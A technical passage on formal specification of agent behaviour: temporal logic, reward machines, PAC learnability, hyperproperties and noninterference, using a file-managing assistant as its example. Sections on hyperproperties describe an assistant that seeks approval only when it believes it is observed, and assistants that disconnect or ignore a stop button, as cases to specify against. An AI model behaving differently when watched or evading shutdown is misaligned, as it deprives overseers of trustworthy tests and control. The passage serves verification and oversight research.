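Unlike a set of traces, a reward function can distinguish between failures. Once the assistant has violated P_safe, J gives it no reason to avoid further unapproved deletions, but a reward of −1 for each one still does.

Rewards can also trade one goal against another. Suppose the assistant receives a penalty of 1 for each step with an open request and 50 for an unapproved deletion. If the user never answers, the penalty for waiting forever adds up to 100 with γ = 0.99, so the assistant does better by deleting the file without approval. If the deletion penalty is 1,000, it does better by waiting. But if γ is then raised to 0.9999, the penalty for waiting forever becomes 10,000, and deletion is again the better choice. A designer who meant approval to be mandatory would have to notice that the discount factor affects whether the assistant does better by ignoring that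 requirement. Abel and colleagues quote a related complaint by Littman and others that it is hard to choose a meaningful penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

Temporal logic can also measure how badly a trace fails, if we replace true and false with numbers. In *robustness semantics*, commonly used with Signal Temporal Logic (a relative of LTL for continuous signals), each basic condition gets a margin that is positive if the condition holds and negative if it fails. "Not" changes the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the lowest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the highest. The trace satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

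We can grade P₁₀ similarly by giving each request a margin of 10 minus the number of steps until the next w. The table below compares this grade with an undiscounted penalty of 1 for every step beyond the tenth, for sessions with three requests.

| Steps until w, for each request | Satisfies P₁₀ | Lowest margin | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | yes | 7 | 0 |
| 12, 3, 3 | no | −2 | −2 |
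| 12, 12, 12 | no | −2 | −6 |
| 40, 3, 3 | no | −30 | −30 |

The margin measures how serious the worst failure is but not how many failures there are, so the second and third sessions have the same margin, although their total rewards differ. However, the margin also measures how well a session succeeds, so a session in which every request takes nine steps would get 1 instead of 7.

Robustness still requires someone to choose a common scale for different kinds of violation. For example, to combine a delay of two steps with a loss of three files, "and" has to compare their margins. Some conditions, such as whether the user approved the deletion, have no natural margin. If every basic condition in P_safe has only the values 1 and −1, the graded formula has only those two values as well. Robustness also differs from a discounted return, because a serious failure lowers the worst margin as much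 after a million steps as it does at the start.

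## Turning a trace specification into a learning objective

A trace specification classifies a whole trace as acceptable or not, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward after every step. This yes-or-no score can almost never be written as a discounted sum of rewards, so researchers require only that the policies that are best under the reward also maximize J, the probability of an acceptable trace. Most methods derive the reward from an automaton for the specification.

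### The product construction

Alur and colleagues describe four steps that most papers on the subject follow:

1. Translate the specification into an automaton.
2. Pair the automaton's mode with the environment's state. The pairs are the states of a new MDP, the *product*.
3. Give a reward whenever the automaton enters an accepting mode.
4. Run an ordinary learning algorithm on the product.

For the file assistant, we can use the five-mode automaton for P, in which modes 1 and 3 are accepting and mode 5 records a violation. Four states and five modes make 20 pairs, but only 11 can occur. For example, reading r always leads to mode 2 or mode 5.

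The table follows one episode in which the user approves a deletion.

| Step | Before | What happens | After | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w, mode 1 | The user makes a request | r, mode 2 | 0 |
| 2 | r, mode 2 | The assistant holds back and the user approves | a, mode 4 | 0 |
| 3 | a, mode 4 | The assistant deletes the file | d, mode 4 | 0 |
| 4 | d, mode 4 | The assistant returns to waiting | w, mode 3 | 1 |

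If the assistant had deleted the file at step 2, the automaton would have entered mode 5, and the assistant could not have earned a reward at any later step.

*Q-learning*, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(x, u) of the return from taking action u in pair x. After a step that leads to x′ and earns R, it moves Q(x, u) part of the way towards R plus γ times the highest estimate for x′. Suppose all estimates start at 0, each update moves halfway, γ is 0.9, and the episode in the table repeats. The first episode changes only the estimate for step 4, which rises to 0.5. In the second, the estimate for deleting after approval rises to ½ · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.225. In the third, the estimate for holding back in r rises to about 0.10. The estimate for deleting at once in r is still 0, so the assistant now estimates a higher return from holding back.

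None of this requires knowing the transition probabilities. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) also points out that the product need not be built in advance. A program can run the environment and the automaton side by side and combine their states after each step.

The learned policy chooses an action for each pair of state and mode, so the assistant has to keep running the automaton after training. Suppose the assistant can also delete files while waiting in state w. A deletion there is acceptable in mode 3, where an approval is still valid, but violates P_safe in mode 1.

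### Reward machines

A *reward machine* is an automaton that outputs a reward at each step. It has a finite set of modes, a starting mode, a rule for the next mode, and a rule for the reward, which can depend on the mode as well as the step. A Markov reward is a reward machine with a single mode. The automaton for P becomes a reward machine if every step into mode 1 or 3 earns a reward of 1 and every other step earns 0.

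The product construction turns any reward machine into a Markov reward on pairs of environment and machine states. Alur and colleagues note that every policy keeps the same value, so an algorithm that can maximise Markov rewards can also maximise the rewards of a reward machine.

An example from *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows why the extra modes are useful. A car can stay where it is or drive to a petrol station, and it should visit the station exactly once. Suppose we judge the car by its *long-run average reward*, the limit of the average reward per step. Under a Markov reward, a car that visits once and then stays away forever has the same average as a car that never visits, because one visit doesn't change the limit. A reward machine with separate modes for no visits, one visit and several visits can give a reward of 1 per step in the mode for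 one visit and 0 in the others.

### What a translation has to preserve

Alur and colleagues define an *optimality-preserving translation* as a computable function that turns a specification into a reward objective. The function takes the states, actions, initial state, labels and specification as input, but not the transition probabilities, since a learner doesn't know them. Every policy that is optimal for the reward must also be optimal for the specification, whatever those probabilities are.

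The converse need not hold. Suppose the file assistant can decline requests, the user makes one request and would approve it at the first opportunity, and γ is 0.9. With a reward of 1 for each step into mode 1 or 3, declining at once gives a return of 9, while waiting for approval and deleting the file gives 7.29. Both satisfy P, so J is 1 either way. A learner that ends up declining every request is a legitimate result of the translation, though it may be less useful to the user.

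### Why discounting fails

Discounted rewards can favour a policy that may succeed quickly over one that is certain to succeed but takes longer. For example, an assistant that needs an approval might learn to ask a person who answers quickly but may refuse, rather than one who is slower but certain to approve.

- Option A is a colleague who answers after 1 step with probability 0.9, and otherwise never answers.
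- Option B is a help desk that always answers after 10 steps.

The specification is "an approval comes eventually", so J is 0.9 for A and 1 for B. A reward of 1 for the approval, discounted by a factor of γ per step, has an expected value of 0.9γ for A and γ¹⁰ for B.

| γ | Score of A | Score of B | Shortest delay for B at which A scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 3 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.904 | 12 steps |
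| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.990 | 107 steps |

Raising γ to 0.99 gives the right answer for a delay of 10 steps, but a help desk that takes 12 steps makes A score higher again. For any fixed γ, some delay has this effect. A designer who knew the delay could choose γ to suit it, but the delay depends on the transition probabilities.

Alur and colleagues prove that changing the rewards cannot solve the problem. For some fixed set of states, actions and labels, every discounted reward machine for "eventually reach the goal" fails under some transition probabilities, because a policy can maximise its reward without being optimal for the specification. Their proof uses an environment with two options. One either reaches the goal at once or never does, and the other leads to a waiting state from which the agent may eventually reach the goal. The proof starts by assuming that a suitable reward machine exists,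 with rewards between 0 and 1.

1. First let the immediate option always succeed and the waiting state last forever. The immediate option is then the only optimal one, so its return must be higher by some amount ε.
2. Choose a number of steps t after which all further rewards together are worth at most ε/2.
3. Now let the waiting state lead to the goal with a tiny probability at each step. The wait almost certainly lasts longer than t steps, so the return of waiting hardly changes, but waiting now reaches the goal with probability 1.
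4. Let the immediate option fail with a very small probability. Its return is still higher, although its probability of reaching the goal is now below 1.

The optimal policy for the reward is therefore not optimal for the specification. The proof does not depend on the machine having finitely many modes, so it holds for every bounded reward that depends on the history. A similar proof works for safety properties.

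### Taking a parameter to its limit

The theorem assumes that the learner keeps the original MDP. A learner can also train in a modified MDP if it can simulate the changes without knowing the transition probabilities. Hahn and colleagues (2019) take this approach, as Alur and colleagues explain.

Hahn and colleagues start from a limit-deterministic automaton and let the learner make the automaton's choices as extra actions. For "requests eventually stop", the extra action moves the automaton from the mode *before* to the mode *after*. If the learner takes it too early, the next request ends the automaton's run and the learner receives no more reward.

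The method then adds a final state to the product. After each visit to an accepting mode, the run jumps to this final state with probability 1 − λ, where λ is slightly below 1. The learner maximises the probability of ever reaching the final state. A run that would visit accepting modes infinitely often reaches it with probability 1. A run with only n accepting visits does not satisfy the specification, but still reaches the final state with probability 1 − λⁿ.

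With λ = 0.99, this false credit is about 0.10 for ten visits and 0.63 for a hundred. With λ = 0.9999, it is about 0.01 for a hundred visits. For every MDP and LTL formula there is some λ beyond which the optimal policies are right, but it depends on the transition probabilities, so the learner can't compute it. In practice people pick a large λ and hope it is large enough.

Hahn and colleagues also showed that a fixed reward for each accepting visit, with a fixed γ below 1, does not always preserve optimality. According to Perez and colleagues, Hahn's group later showed that Rabin automata, which early work in the field used, are unsuitable for *model-free* learning, in which algorithms such as Q-learning never estimate the transition probabilities. One difficulty is that visiting a mode can count in favour of one of a Rabin automaton's pairs and against another, so there is no obvious reward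 to give for that visit.

Another scheme uses two discount factors, γ₁ for accepting modes and a larger γ₂ for the rest. Each step in an accepting mode gives a reward of 1 − γ₁, so a run that stays in accepting modes forever has a return of 1. Because γ₂ is close to 1, long gaps between accepting visits reduce the return only slightly. Alur and colleagues show how to convert the problem into an ordinary one with a single discount factor by rescaling the rewards and ending some runs at random. For example, to turn a factor of 0.99 into 0.9 in some state, the run must end there with probability 1 − 0.9/0.99, or 1 in 11. This scheme also preserves optimality only when the discount factors are high enough for the particular MDP.

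### Long-run average reward

Reaching a goal late does not lower the long-run average reward, which makes "eventually" easy to translate. A reward machine can give a reward of 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every later step. The average is then 1 for every trace that reaches the goal and 0 for every other trace, so the expected average equals J. For a safety property, the machine gives a reward of 1 per step until a violation and 0 afterwards.

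A requirement that something happen infinitely often is harder to turn into a reward. Suppose the specification is G F w, which requires the assistant to keep returning to waiting, and each step in w gives a reward of 1. An assistant that is in w on every thousandth step satisfies the specification but averages only 0.001. An assistant that stays in w forever with probability 0.9, and otherwise never returns to it, averages 0.9 despite having a lower J. Alur and colleagues prove that every reward machine that reads only labels fails for such a specification in some environment. They left open whether a machine that reads the full states could succeed.

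*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* settles this question by constructing such a machine for every omega-regular specification. The construction relies on *end components*, which are parts of the product where the agent, using only certain allowed actions, can stay forever and reach any pair from any other. An end component is accepting if visiting all of its pairs infinitely often would satisfy the specification. With probability 1, a trace that satisfies the specification eventually enters an accepting end component and stays there.

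Rewarding the agent just for being in an accepting component would not work. Suppose the assistant can move freely between r and w, and the specification is again G F w. The component made up of r and w is accepting, so the assistant would be rewarded even if it stayed in r forever and never visited w. The machine therefore uses smaller components in which each pair has exactly one allowed action. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the assistant takes the allowed actions and stops if the assistant deviates. An assistant that keeps taking them visits every pair in the component infinitely often with probability 1, so a trace with an average reward of 1 almost surely satisfies the specification.

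Finding the components requires knowing which transitions are possible. If the designer knows this, the machine can be about as small as the automaton, even if the probabilities are unknown. Otherwise the machine records every transition seen so far, computes the components from that record, and revises them when a new transition appears. An agent that has lost its reward by deviating can then earn it again.

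For the file assistant, 20 pairs, three actions and four possible next states allow up to 240 transitions, so there are up to 2²⁴⁰ such records. The construction is mainly of theoretical interest, because nobody would write out a machine that large in full.

No algorithm that learns from average rewards can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a number of samples fixed in advance. The 2024 paper instead solves a sequence of discounted problems. In round k, its algorithm uses the discount factor γ = 1 − 1/k and tries to find a policy within 1/k of the optimum, with a failure probability of at most 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. The paper proves that from some round onwards every policy the algorithm finds is exactly optimal for the average reward, and therefore for the specification, though an observer can't tell whether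 the algorithm has reached that round.

### How many samples are enough?

A *PAC* guarantee, as defined earlier, requires a number of samples that we can calculate without knowing the transition probabilities. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a trace satisfies it. "No deletion in the first ten states" meets this condition, but P_safe and P_live do not.

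They explain the negative half with two environments that are almost identical. In both, the agent starts in a state g and has two actions, each of which usually leaves it in g. In one environment, action 1 leads to a good state h with probability p, and action 2 leads to a bad state q with probability p. In the other, the actions are swapped. The specification is "eventually reach h", so always taking the action that can lead to h succeeds with probability 1.

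Until the agent has left g at least once, it can only guess which action is right. After N samples, the probability that it has left g is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a billion, a million samples give the agent about a 0.1% chance of having learned anything. More samples help for that value of p, but for any fixed N there is a smaller p that makes the chance negligible again. The rule "never reach q" has the same problem.

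In the same year, Alur and colleagues independently proved that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for all safety properties. They attribute this to a lack of *robustness*. In one of their examples, an arbitrarily small error in the estimated transition probabilities makes the learner choose a policy that satisfies the specification with probability 0 instead of 1. Discounted rewards are robust because a small error in the probabilities changes the return only slightly.

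A guarantee becomes possible if the learner knows something more about the environment. Perez and colleagues use the *ε-recurrence time*, T. For a fixed policy, this is the shortest time in which a run has probability at least 1 − ε of visiting every state of some inescapable part of the environment twice. A part is inescapable if a run can move around within it forever but cannot leave it. For an MDP, T is the largest such time over all deterministic policies that depend only on the current state.

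T lets us judge an infinite trace from a finite one. We run the policy for T steps, draw a graph of the transitions that occurred, and find the part of the graph that the run could no longer leave. The run counts as a success if staying there forever would satisfy the specification. If ε = 0.05, 738 such runs are enough to estimate a policy's J to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

Perez and colleagues' algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from samples. It assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough in a given state leads to certain success. The policy that looks best in this optimistic model therefore either performs well or leads to actions that need more samples. The algorithm stops when the policy can no longer reach any such action within T steps. With a probability the user chooses in advance, the resulting policy's J is within 6ε of the highest possible, and the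 number of samples is polynomial in the relevant quantities, including T.

The user has to know T or an upper bound on it. Perez and colleagues give a bound that depends on the number of states and the smallest nonzero transition probability. For the file assistant's 11 possible pairs, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, their formula gives about 8 trillion steps. The true T may be far smaller, but the user would have to learn that from another source. Other algorithms they survey require the user to know the smallest nonzero transition probability or which transitions are possible.

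### Discounted temporal logic

We can change the specification instead of looking for a better algorithm. Discounted variants of LTL give less weight to distant events. In a simple version, "eventually p" has value γⁿ if p first holds after n steps, and "always p" has value 1 − γⁿ if p first fails after n steps.

Yang and colleagues proved in 2023 that one such variant, which Littman and others proposed in 2017, is PAC-learnable. They proved the same for discounted reward machines and the scheme with two discount factors. All three objectives are continuous, which is enough for learnability.

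Perez and colleagues object that discounted logic differs significantly in meaning from LTL. In the example of the two people who can approve a deletion, the scores of 0.81 and 0.35 with γ = 0.9 are exactly the values of "eventually an approval comes" in the simple version, so the colleague who may never answer scores higher. The change to "always keep the disk intact" is more worrying. With γ = 0.99, an assistant that wipes the disk after 1,000 steps scores about 0.99996 out of 1. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the assistant will still be running by then.

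### What recent systems achieve

Much recent research trains one policy to follow many formulas, including formulas absent from training. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işik and colleagues, 2026) compares five such methods on a benchmark with 19 environment variants. The tasks include moving between letters on a grid, steering robots between coloured zones, and guiding a robot arm to coloured regions. A typical formula requires the robot to visit the blue and green zones again and again and never enter the yellow or magenta ones.

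The next table gives results for tasks of limited length in the coloured zones. "Familiar" formulas come from the same distribution as the training formulas, and "new" ones do not. Each figure is an average over five training runs with 100 trials each.

| Method | Success, familiar | Success, new | Violations, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% | 4% | 40% |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 63% | 11% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 69% | 15% |
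| DeepLTL | 84% | 71% | 13% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 96% | 1% |

The remaining trials ran out of time. LTL2Action gives the policy an encoding of the whole remaining formula, and it almost always fails when the formula's structure is unfamiliar. GenZ-LTL gives the policy only the current subgoal, which may be familiar even if the whole formula is not. It also treats places to avoid as hard constraints. GenZ-LTL is Guo and colleagues' own earlier method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

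No finite trial can confirm success on a task that never ends, so Guo and colleagues count violations and visits to accepting modes. When the robot had to keep returning to two zones and avoid two others, it entered a forbidden zone in 46% of trials with GCRL-LTL, 34% with DeepLTL and 4% with GenZ-LTL.

Tasks for several robots were harder still. When the robots had to reach zones together, GCRL-LTL succeeded in 44% of trials, DeepLTL in 51% and GenZ-LTL in 69%. Guo and colleagues had trained these policies for single robots and transferred them without further training, so the figures are weak evidence of what methods designed for teams could do. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that coloured zones are far from real applications.

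A reward that comes only at the end of a task is hard to learn from, as the slow progress of the file assistant's Q-values suggested. Olivieri and colleagues combine two ways of learning more from each attempt. In the first, a program can work out, after each step in the environment, what the reward machine would have done from each of its modes. A single approval then provides experience for all five modes of the automaton for P, including those the assistant was not in.

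The other technique, *hindsight experience replay*, learns from failures by changing the goal afterwards. If a warehouse robot takes a box to the wrong place, the algorithm also stores the attempt as a successful delivery to that place. The technique requires goals with parts that the algorithm can replace, such as the coordinates in Olivieri and colleagues' first-order conditions. A general-purpose solver checks whether the conditions hold, and the formula still translates into a finite automaton. In their experiments on continuous control, adding a tailored form of hindsight replay improved on the reward-machine technique alone and was essential for tasks with complex goals.

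Sometimes the formula itself gives the learner too little guidance. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, which rewrites a specification when training fails. It represents the task as a graph in which each edge means "get from this region to that one while staying in the safe area". If the policy for an edge succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec examines sample runs and tries four changes in turn:

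- shrink the target region or the safe area to exclude places where runs failed;
- add a waypoint between the two regions;
- remove starting points from which runs failed;
- add another route to the target.

In one example, a robot has to cross nine rooms by passing through a middle region that contains a trap it cannot leave. The original specification counts reaching any point in the middle region as progress, so the robot can satisfy the first half of the task by entering the trap. AutoSpec excludes the trap from the specified region, and the robot learns a policy that succeeds more often.

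Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every trace that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the original. A policy's probability of satisfying the original is therefore at least as high as its probability of satisfying the new one. The proof does not guarantee that the new specification still permits the best policy. AutoSpec bases its exclusions on a limited number of runs by an imperfect policy, so it may remove a region that a better policy could have used.

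## Requirements that no set of traces can state

Some requirements depend on comparing an agent's traces. For example, if an assistant must treat all users alike, one trace may show how it treated Ana but not how it would have treated Bo. Under the inclusion definition, an agent satisfies P if each of its traces is in P. This definition checks each trace separately, so no P can express such a requirement.

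### A test with three agents

Suppose agents A and B meet a requirement and agent C does not, although A or B can produce every trace that C can produce. Then no set of traces expresses the requirement under inclusion:

1. If a set P expressed it, T(A) and T(B) would both be subsets of P.
2. Then T(C) ⊆ T(A) ∪ T(B) ⊆ P, so C would meet the requirement, but it does not.

The table applies the test to three requirements.

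| Requirement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act the same whether or not you believe you are observed | Always asks for approval | Never asks | Asks only when it believes it is observed |
| Treat Ana and Bo alike | Grants every request | Declines every request | Grants Ana's requests and declines Bo's |
| Keep the average wait over all runs to at most 10 steps | Some runs take 2 steps, others 14 | Same as A | Every run takes 14 steps |

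In the first row, B violates P_safe but does so consistently, so it meets the requirement in the table. An assistant whose traces are all in P_safe satisfies P_safe whatever it believes. Comparing observed and unobserved runs therefore matters mainly for behaviour that no rule covers, and for testers, who need to know whether their results also hold when nobody is watching. The requirement can be stated only if the states record what the assistant believes. Logs rarely contain this information, so testers vary the clues that someone is watching and check whether the behaviour changes.

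The second row assumes that each run serves one user. If Ana and Bo make requests in the same run, "identical requests get identical answers" can be written as a set of traces.

The last row needs only one agent besides C, because removing A's quick runs is enough to raise the average from 8 to 14. A limit on the average wait *within* each run would be a trace property, but it is a different requirement, since it would reject A for its slow runs.

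The test can miss requirements that no set of traces expresses. Suppose an agent must have one deadline, the same for all its runs, by which it first reaches w. If A always reaches w within 5 steps and B within 100, any agent built from their traces reaches w within 100. But a set P expressing this requirement would have to contain every trace that reaches w, because an agent with only that trace has a deadline. P would then also allow an agent that can produce all those traces, which has no deadline because there is no limit on how long they take to reach w.

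A suitable P exists if and only if the requirement still holds after removing traces from an agent that meets it and after combining any number of agents that meet it, even infinitely many. P is then the union of all the trace sets that meet the requirement.

### Hyperproperties and noninterference

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a *hyperproperty* as a set of sets of traces. An agent satisfies a hyperproperty H if its whole trace set T(A) is a member of H. Every trace property P is equivalent to the hyperproperty containing all subsets of P, but most hyperproperties have no equivalent trace property. With only three possible traces, there are 2³ = 8 trace properties and 2⁸ = 256 hyperproperties.

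The standard example is *noninterference*, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. It requires that secret inputs have no effect on what an observer without access to them can see.

Suppose the file assistant manages a shared drive. Bo asks whether the file name "merger" is available, and the secret is whether Ana already has a private file with that name. Consider two traces:

- σ₁: Ana has no such file, and the assistant replies "free".
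- σ₂: Ana has such a file, and the assistant replies "taken".

An assistant that always replies "free" can produce σ₁, and one that always replies "taken" can produce σ₂. Bo learns nothing about Ana's files from either assistant. But if an assistant's only traces are σ₁ and σ₂, Bo can learn from its reply whether Ana has the file. So by the test, no set of traces expresses noninterference.

Noninterference has several versions because systems differ in how much freedom they need. *Observational determinism* requires that any two runs that look the same to the observer at the start continue to look the same. This can be too strict. In a conference management example from *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025), an editor would have to make the same decision every time the observer saw the same information. *Generalized noninterference* allows these decisions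 to differ. It requires that for any two runs, there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with everything the observer sees in the other.

An assistant that may answer Bo with either word, whatever Ana has, satisfies the generalized version. If a developer settles this choice by making the assistant look in Ana's folder, the new assistant keeps only the traces σ₁ and σ₂, and it leaks the secret. For trace properties, verifying a model that leaves choices open also covers every version that settles them. Clarkson and Schneider note that this inference can fail for hyperproperties. The inference still holds for observational determinism, because removing runs cannot create a pair that differs.

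The result also depends on what the states record. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a program that counts a secret number down to zero. Its visible output never changes, so it satisfies observational determinism, but anyone who can time it learns roughly how large the number was. Some systems have to reveal part of a secret. A password checker must reveal whether a password is correct, so its specification has to permit that disclosure and forbid others.

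### Quantifying over traces

Clarkson and colleagues introduced *HyperLTL*, which adds quantifiers over traces to LTL. A formula starts with quantifiers such as ∀π ("for every trace π of the agent") and ∃π ("for some trace π of the agent"). These are followed by an LTL formula in which each proposition has a subscript showing which trace it refers to. Ordinary LTL specifications correspond to formulas with a single ∀. CTL* also has quantifiers over paths, but Clarkson and colleagues explain that only one path is in scope at a time, so a CTL* formula cannot compare two paths.

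To write the requirement about observation, let q mean that the user makes a request at this step, a that the user approves, and d that the assistant deletes a file. Let b mean that the assistant believes it is observed. The requirement, for deletions, is

∀π ∀π′ ((d_π ↔ d_π′) W ¬((q_π ↔ q_π′) ∧ (a_π ↔ a_π′))).

In any two runs, the assistant must delete files at the same steps for as long as the user behaves the same way. The formula does not contain b, so it also applies to pairs of runs with different beliefs. Other actions would need similar conditions.

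This formula also rejects an assistant that ignores b but chooses at random when to delete an approved file. A formula modelled on generalized noninterference accepts it:

∀π ∀π′ ∃π″ G((b_π″ ↔ b_π) ∧ (q_π″ ↔ q_π′) ∧ (a_π″ ↔ a_π′) ∧ (d_π″ ↔ d_π′)).

This formula requires that whatever happened in one run could also happen with the beliefs from any other run, but not that it be equally likely. An assistant can therefore satisfy it while deleting without approval in 1 in 1,000 runs when it believes it is observed and in 999 in 1,000 when it does not. To rule that out, we would also have to compare probabilities.

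Comparing traces also makes it possible to specify what someone knows. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) defines an agent as knowing a fact on a trace if the fact holds on every trace the agent cannot tell apart from that one. "The user always knows whether a file is gone" is therefore a requirement on the whole set of traces.

HyperLTL cannot express every hyperproperty. According to Finkbeiner's survey, it cannot express a common deadline for all runs, although a related first-order logic can. Finkbeiner adds that Clarkson and Schneider's definition arguably covers fairness, privacy and explainability too, but that no specification language yet unifies them.

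### Running two copies side by side

*Self-composition* turns some comparisons between runs into trace properties of a larger system. The composition S × S runs two copies of a system S in step, and each of its states is a pair of states of S. A requirement on two traces of S then becomes a requirement on one trace of S × S.

We can do the same with a program by running it twice with separate variables. Take the one-line program l := h, which copies a secret h into a visible variable l. The combined program is

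l := h; l′ := h′.

Noninterference now means that if l = l′ at the start, then l = l′ at the end, whatever h and h′ are. Starting with h = 0 and h′ = 1 gives l = 0 and l′ = 1, so an ordinary verification tool can find the leak.

For the assistant that asks for approval only when it believes it is observed, we give both copies the same request but make only one believe it is observed. That copy waits for approval while the other deletes the file, so the composition soon reaches the pair (r, d). The user has behaved identically in both copies, so the prefix up to that pair is a bad prefix for the composition.

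Clarkson and Schneider extend safety to hyperproperties by replacing the bad prefix with a finite set of finite traces. Once a system has produced such a set, extending the traces or adding more cannot make its behaviour acceptable. If k traces are always enough to show a violation, the requirement is *k-safety*. Observational determinism is 2-safety because two runs are enough to show a violation. They prove that every k-safety requirement on a system S is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of S, so we can prove the requirement with an inductive invariant over those copies.

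Some requirements cannot be checked with any fixed number of copies of the system. Suppose a system splits a secret into k shares and must never reveal all of them, even across different runs. For a fixed k, this requirement is k-safety, because each run might reveal only one share, and it would then take k runs to show a violation. If the requirement must hold for every k, the number of copies needed has no upper bound.

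A limit on the average wait over all runs is not k-safety for any k, because adding enough quick runs can bring the average back down, however slow the observed runs are. Clarkson and Schneider call such requirements *liveness hyperproperties* and prove that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty. In *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)*, Schneider describes extending self-composition to a larger class of hyperproperties, including the security conditions he had encountered.

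Researchers have proved versions of noninterference for substantial systems. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) describes a technique called *unwinding*, which involves showing that each step from a pair of states an attacker cannot distinguish leads to another such pair. Barthe lists the operating-system kernel seL4 among the systems with machine-checked proofs of this kind, but notes that relatively few machine-checked formalizations deal with hyperproperties in general.

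### The cost of checking

The next table gives worst-case complexities from Finkbeiner's survey. For model checking, complexity is measured in the size of the model, with the formula fixed. An *alternation* is a change from ∀ to ∃ or back.

| Quantifiers | Checking a model | Deciding satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Only ∀, or only ∃ | Logarithmic memory, with nondeterministic choices | PSPACE |
| ∃ followed by ∀ | PSPACE | Exponential memory |
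| ∀ followed by ∃ | PSPACE | Undecidable |
| Two alternations | Exponential memory | Undecidable in general |

Each further alternation adds another exponential to the complexity of model checking. Without alternation, model checking takes polynomial time, but two copies of a model with a million states still produce up to a trillion pairs of states. Clarkson and colleagues' first prototype also handled formulas with an alternation. Its running time grew exponentially with the program's size and doubly exponentially with the formula's length, which they called impractical for real programs.

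Alternation is computationally demanding because of how the standard algorithm eliminates quantifiers. To check ∀π ∃π′ ψ, it first builds a Büchi automaton that accepts every trace π for which a suitable partner π′ exists. This automaton is nondeterministic because it has to guess the partner. The algorithm then looks for a trace of the model that the automaton does not accept, which requires the automaton's complement, and the complement can be exponentially larger.

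A method that takes less computation treats the problem as a game. One player builds π a step at a time, and the other answers each step with the next step of π′. If the second player has a winning strategy, the model satisfies the formula. But the second player may lose even when every π has a suitable π′. Suppose π′ must start with state a if π ever contains a deletion, and with state w otherwise. If the model has traces that start with a and traces that start with w, every π has a partner, but the second player must choose the first state of π′ before knowing whether π will contain a deletion. Finkbeiner reports that adding *prophecy variables*, which supply information about the future of π, can make the method complete.

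Monitoring also becomes harder, because a monitor has to store earlier runs. Checking a rule about pairs of runs over 1,000 sessions may take 499,500 comparisons. The monitor can still report a violation of observational determinism from two conflicting finite runs. It may never reach a final verdict on a formula with ∀ followed by ∃, because a later run could be the one that satisfies the ∃. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) describes a security requirement of this form, in which every run must look to the public like some run that started in a public state.

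*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) separates requirements for language-model agents in a similar way. Several of its classes are safety properties of single traces, so a monitor that watches one run at a time can enforce them. One class of disclosure rules is 2-safety and generally has no equivalent trace property. In some cases, such a rule becomes trivial, meaning every system satisfies it.

### What could still happen

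Suppose a user must be able to stop the agent in every state it can reach. Let A be an assistant with a working stop button, and let C be the same assistant with the button disconnected. C's only trace is w w w…, which A also produces if nobody presses the button. Any set that contains all of A's traces therefore contains C's, so no set of traces can express the requirement, which A meets and C does not.

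Even a hyperproperty may not be enough to state a requirement if the labels leave out part of the state. Suppose two assistants both show the label w until the user stops them, and *stop* forever afterwards. The first always responds to the stop button. The second can enter a hidden mode at any time after the first step, and ignores the button from then on. Both can produce w forever, or any positive number of w's followed by *stop* forever. They have the same set of label sequences, so they satisfy the same hyperproperties over those labels, but only the first can always be stopped.

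The CTL formula AG EF *stop* does distinguish them, because no branch from the hidden mode leads to *stop*. *HyperCTL\** allows path quantifiers anywhere in a formula, so it can combine this kind of branching with comparisons between paths.

AG EF *stop* requires only that some sequence of events leads to a stop. An assistant that can decide to stop but ignores its user could satisfy it. If the user has to be able to force a stop, the user needs a strategy in every state that leads to a stop whatever the assistant does.

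The rule "whenever the user presses the button, the assistant stops within two steps" is an ordinary trace property, and a monitor can check it. But it also holds in every run where the user cannot reach the button, so it does not guarantee that stopping remains possible.

### How often it happens

"At least 99% of runs are acceptable" is a requirement on the probability of the set P. Two assistants can have the same traces and differ on this requirement. Suppose each can produce r a d w w w… and r d w w w…, but one deletes without approval in 1 run in 1,000 and the other in half of its runs. Only the first meets the threshold for P_safe, although T(A) is the same for both. No hyperproperty over these traces can separate them either, nor can one express a limit on the average wait when the average weights runs by how often they occur.

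The set P still determines which runs are acceptable, and for sessions that end we can test the threshold by sampling. If fewer than 99% of runs were acceptable, the chance of seeing 299 acceptable runs in a row would be below 5%, provided the runs are independent and take place under the same conditions.

Some requirements compare probabilities across runs. *Probabilistic noninterference* requires every sequence of visible events to have the same probability whatever the secret is. A similar rule would exclude the assistant that usually behaves well only when it believes it is observed. Finkbeiner lists several logics for such requirements, including PHL and HyperPCTL.

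### Putting more into the state

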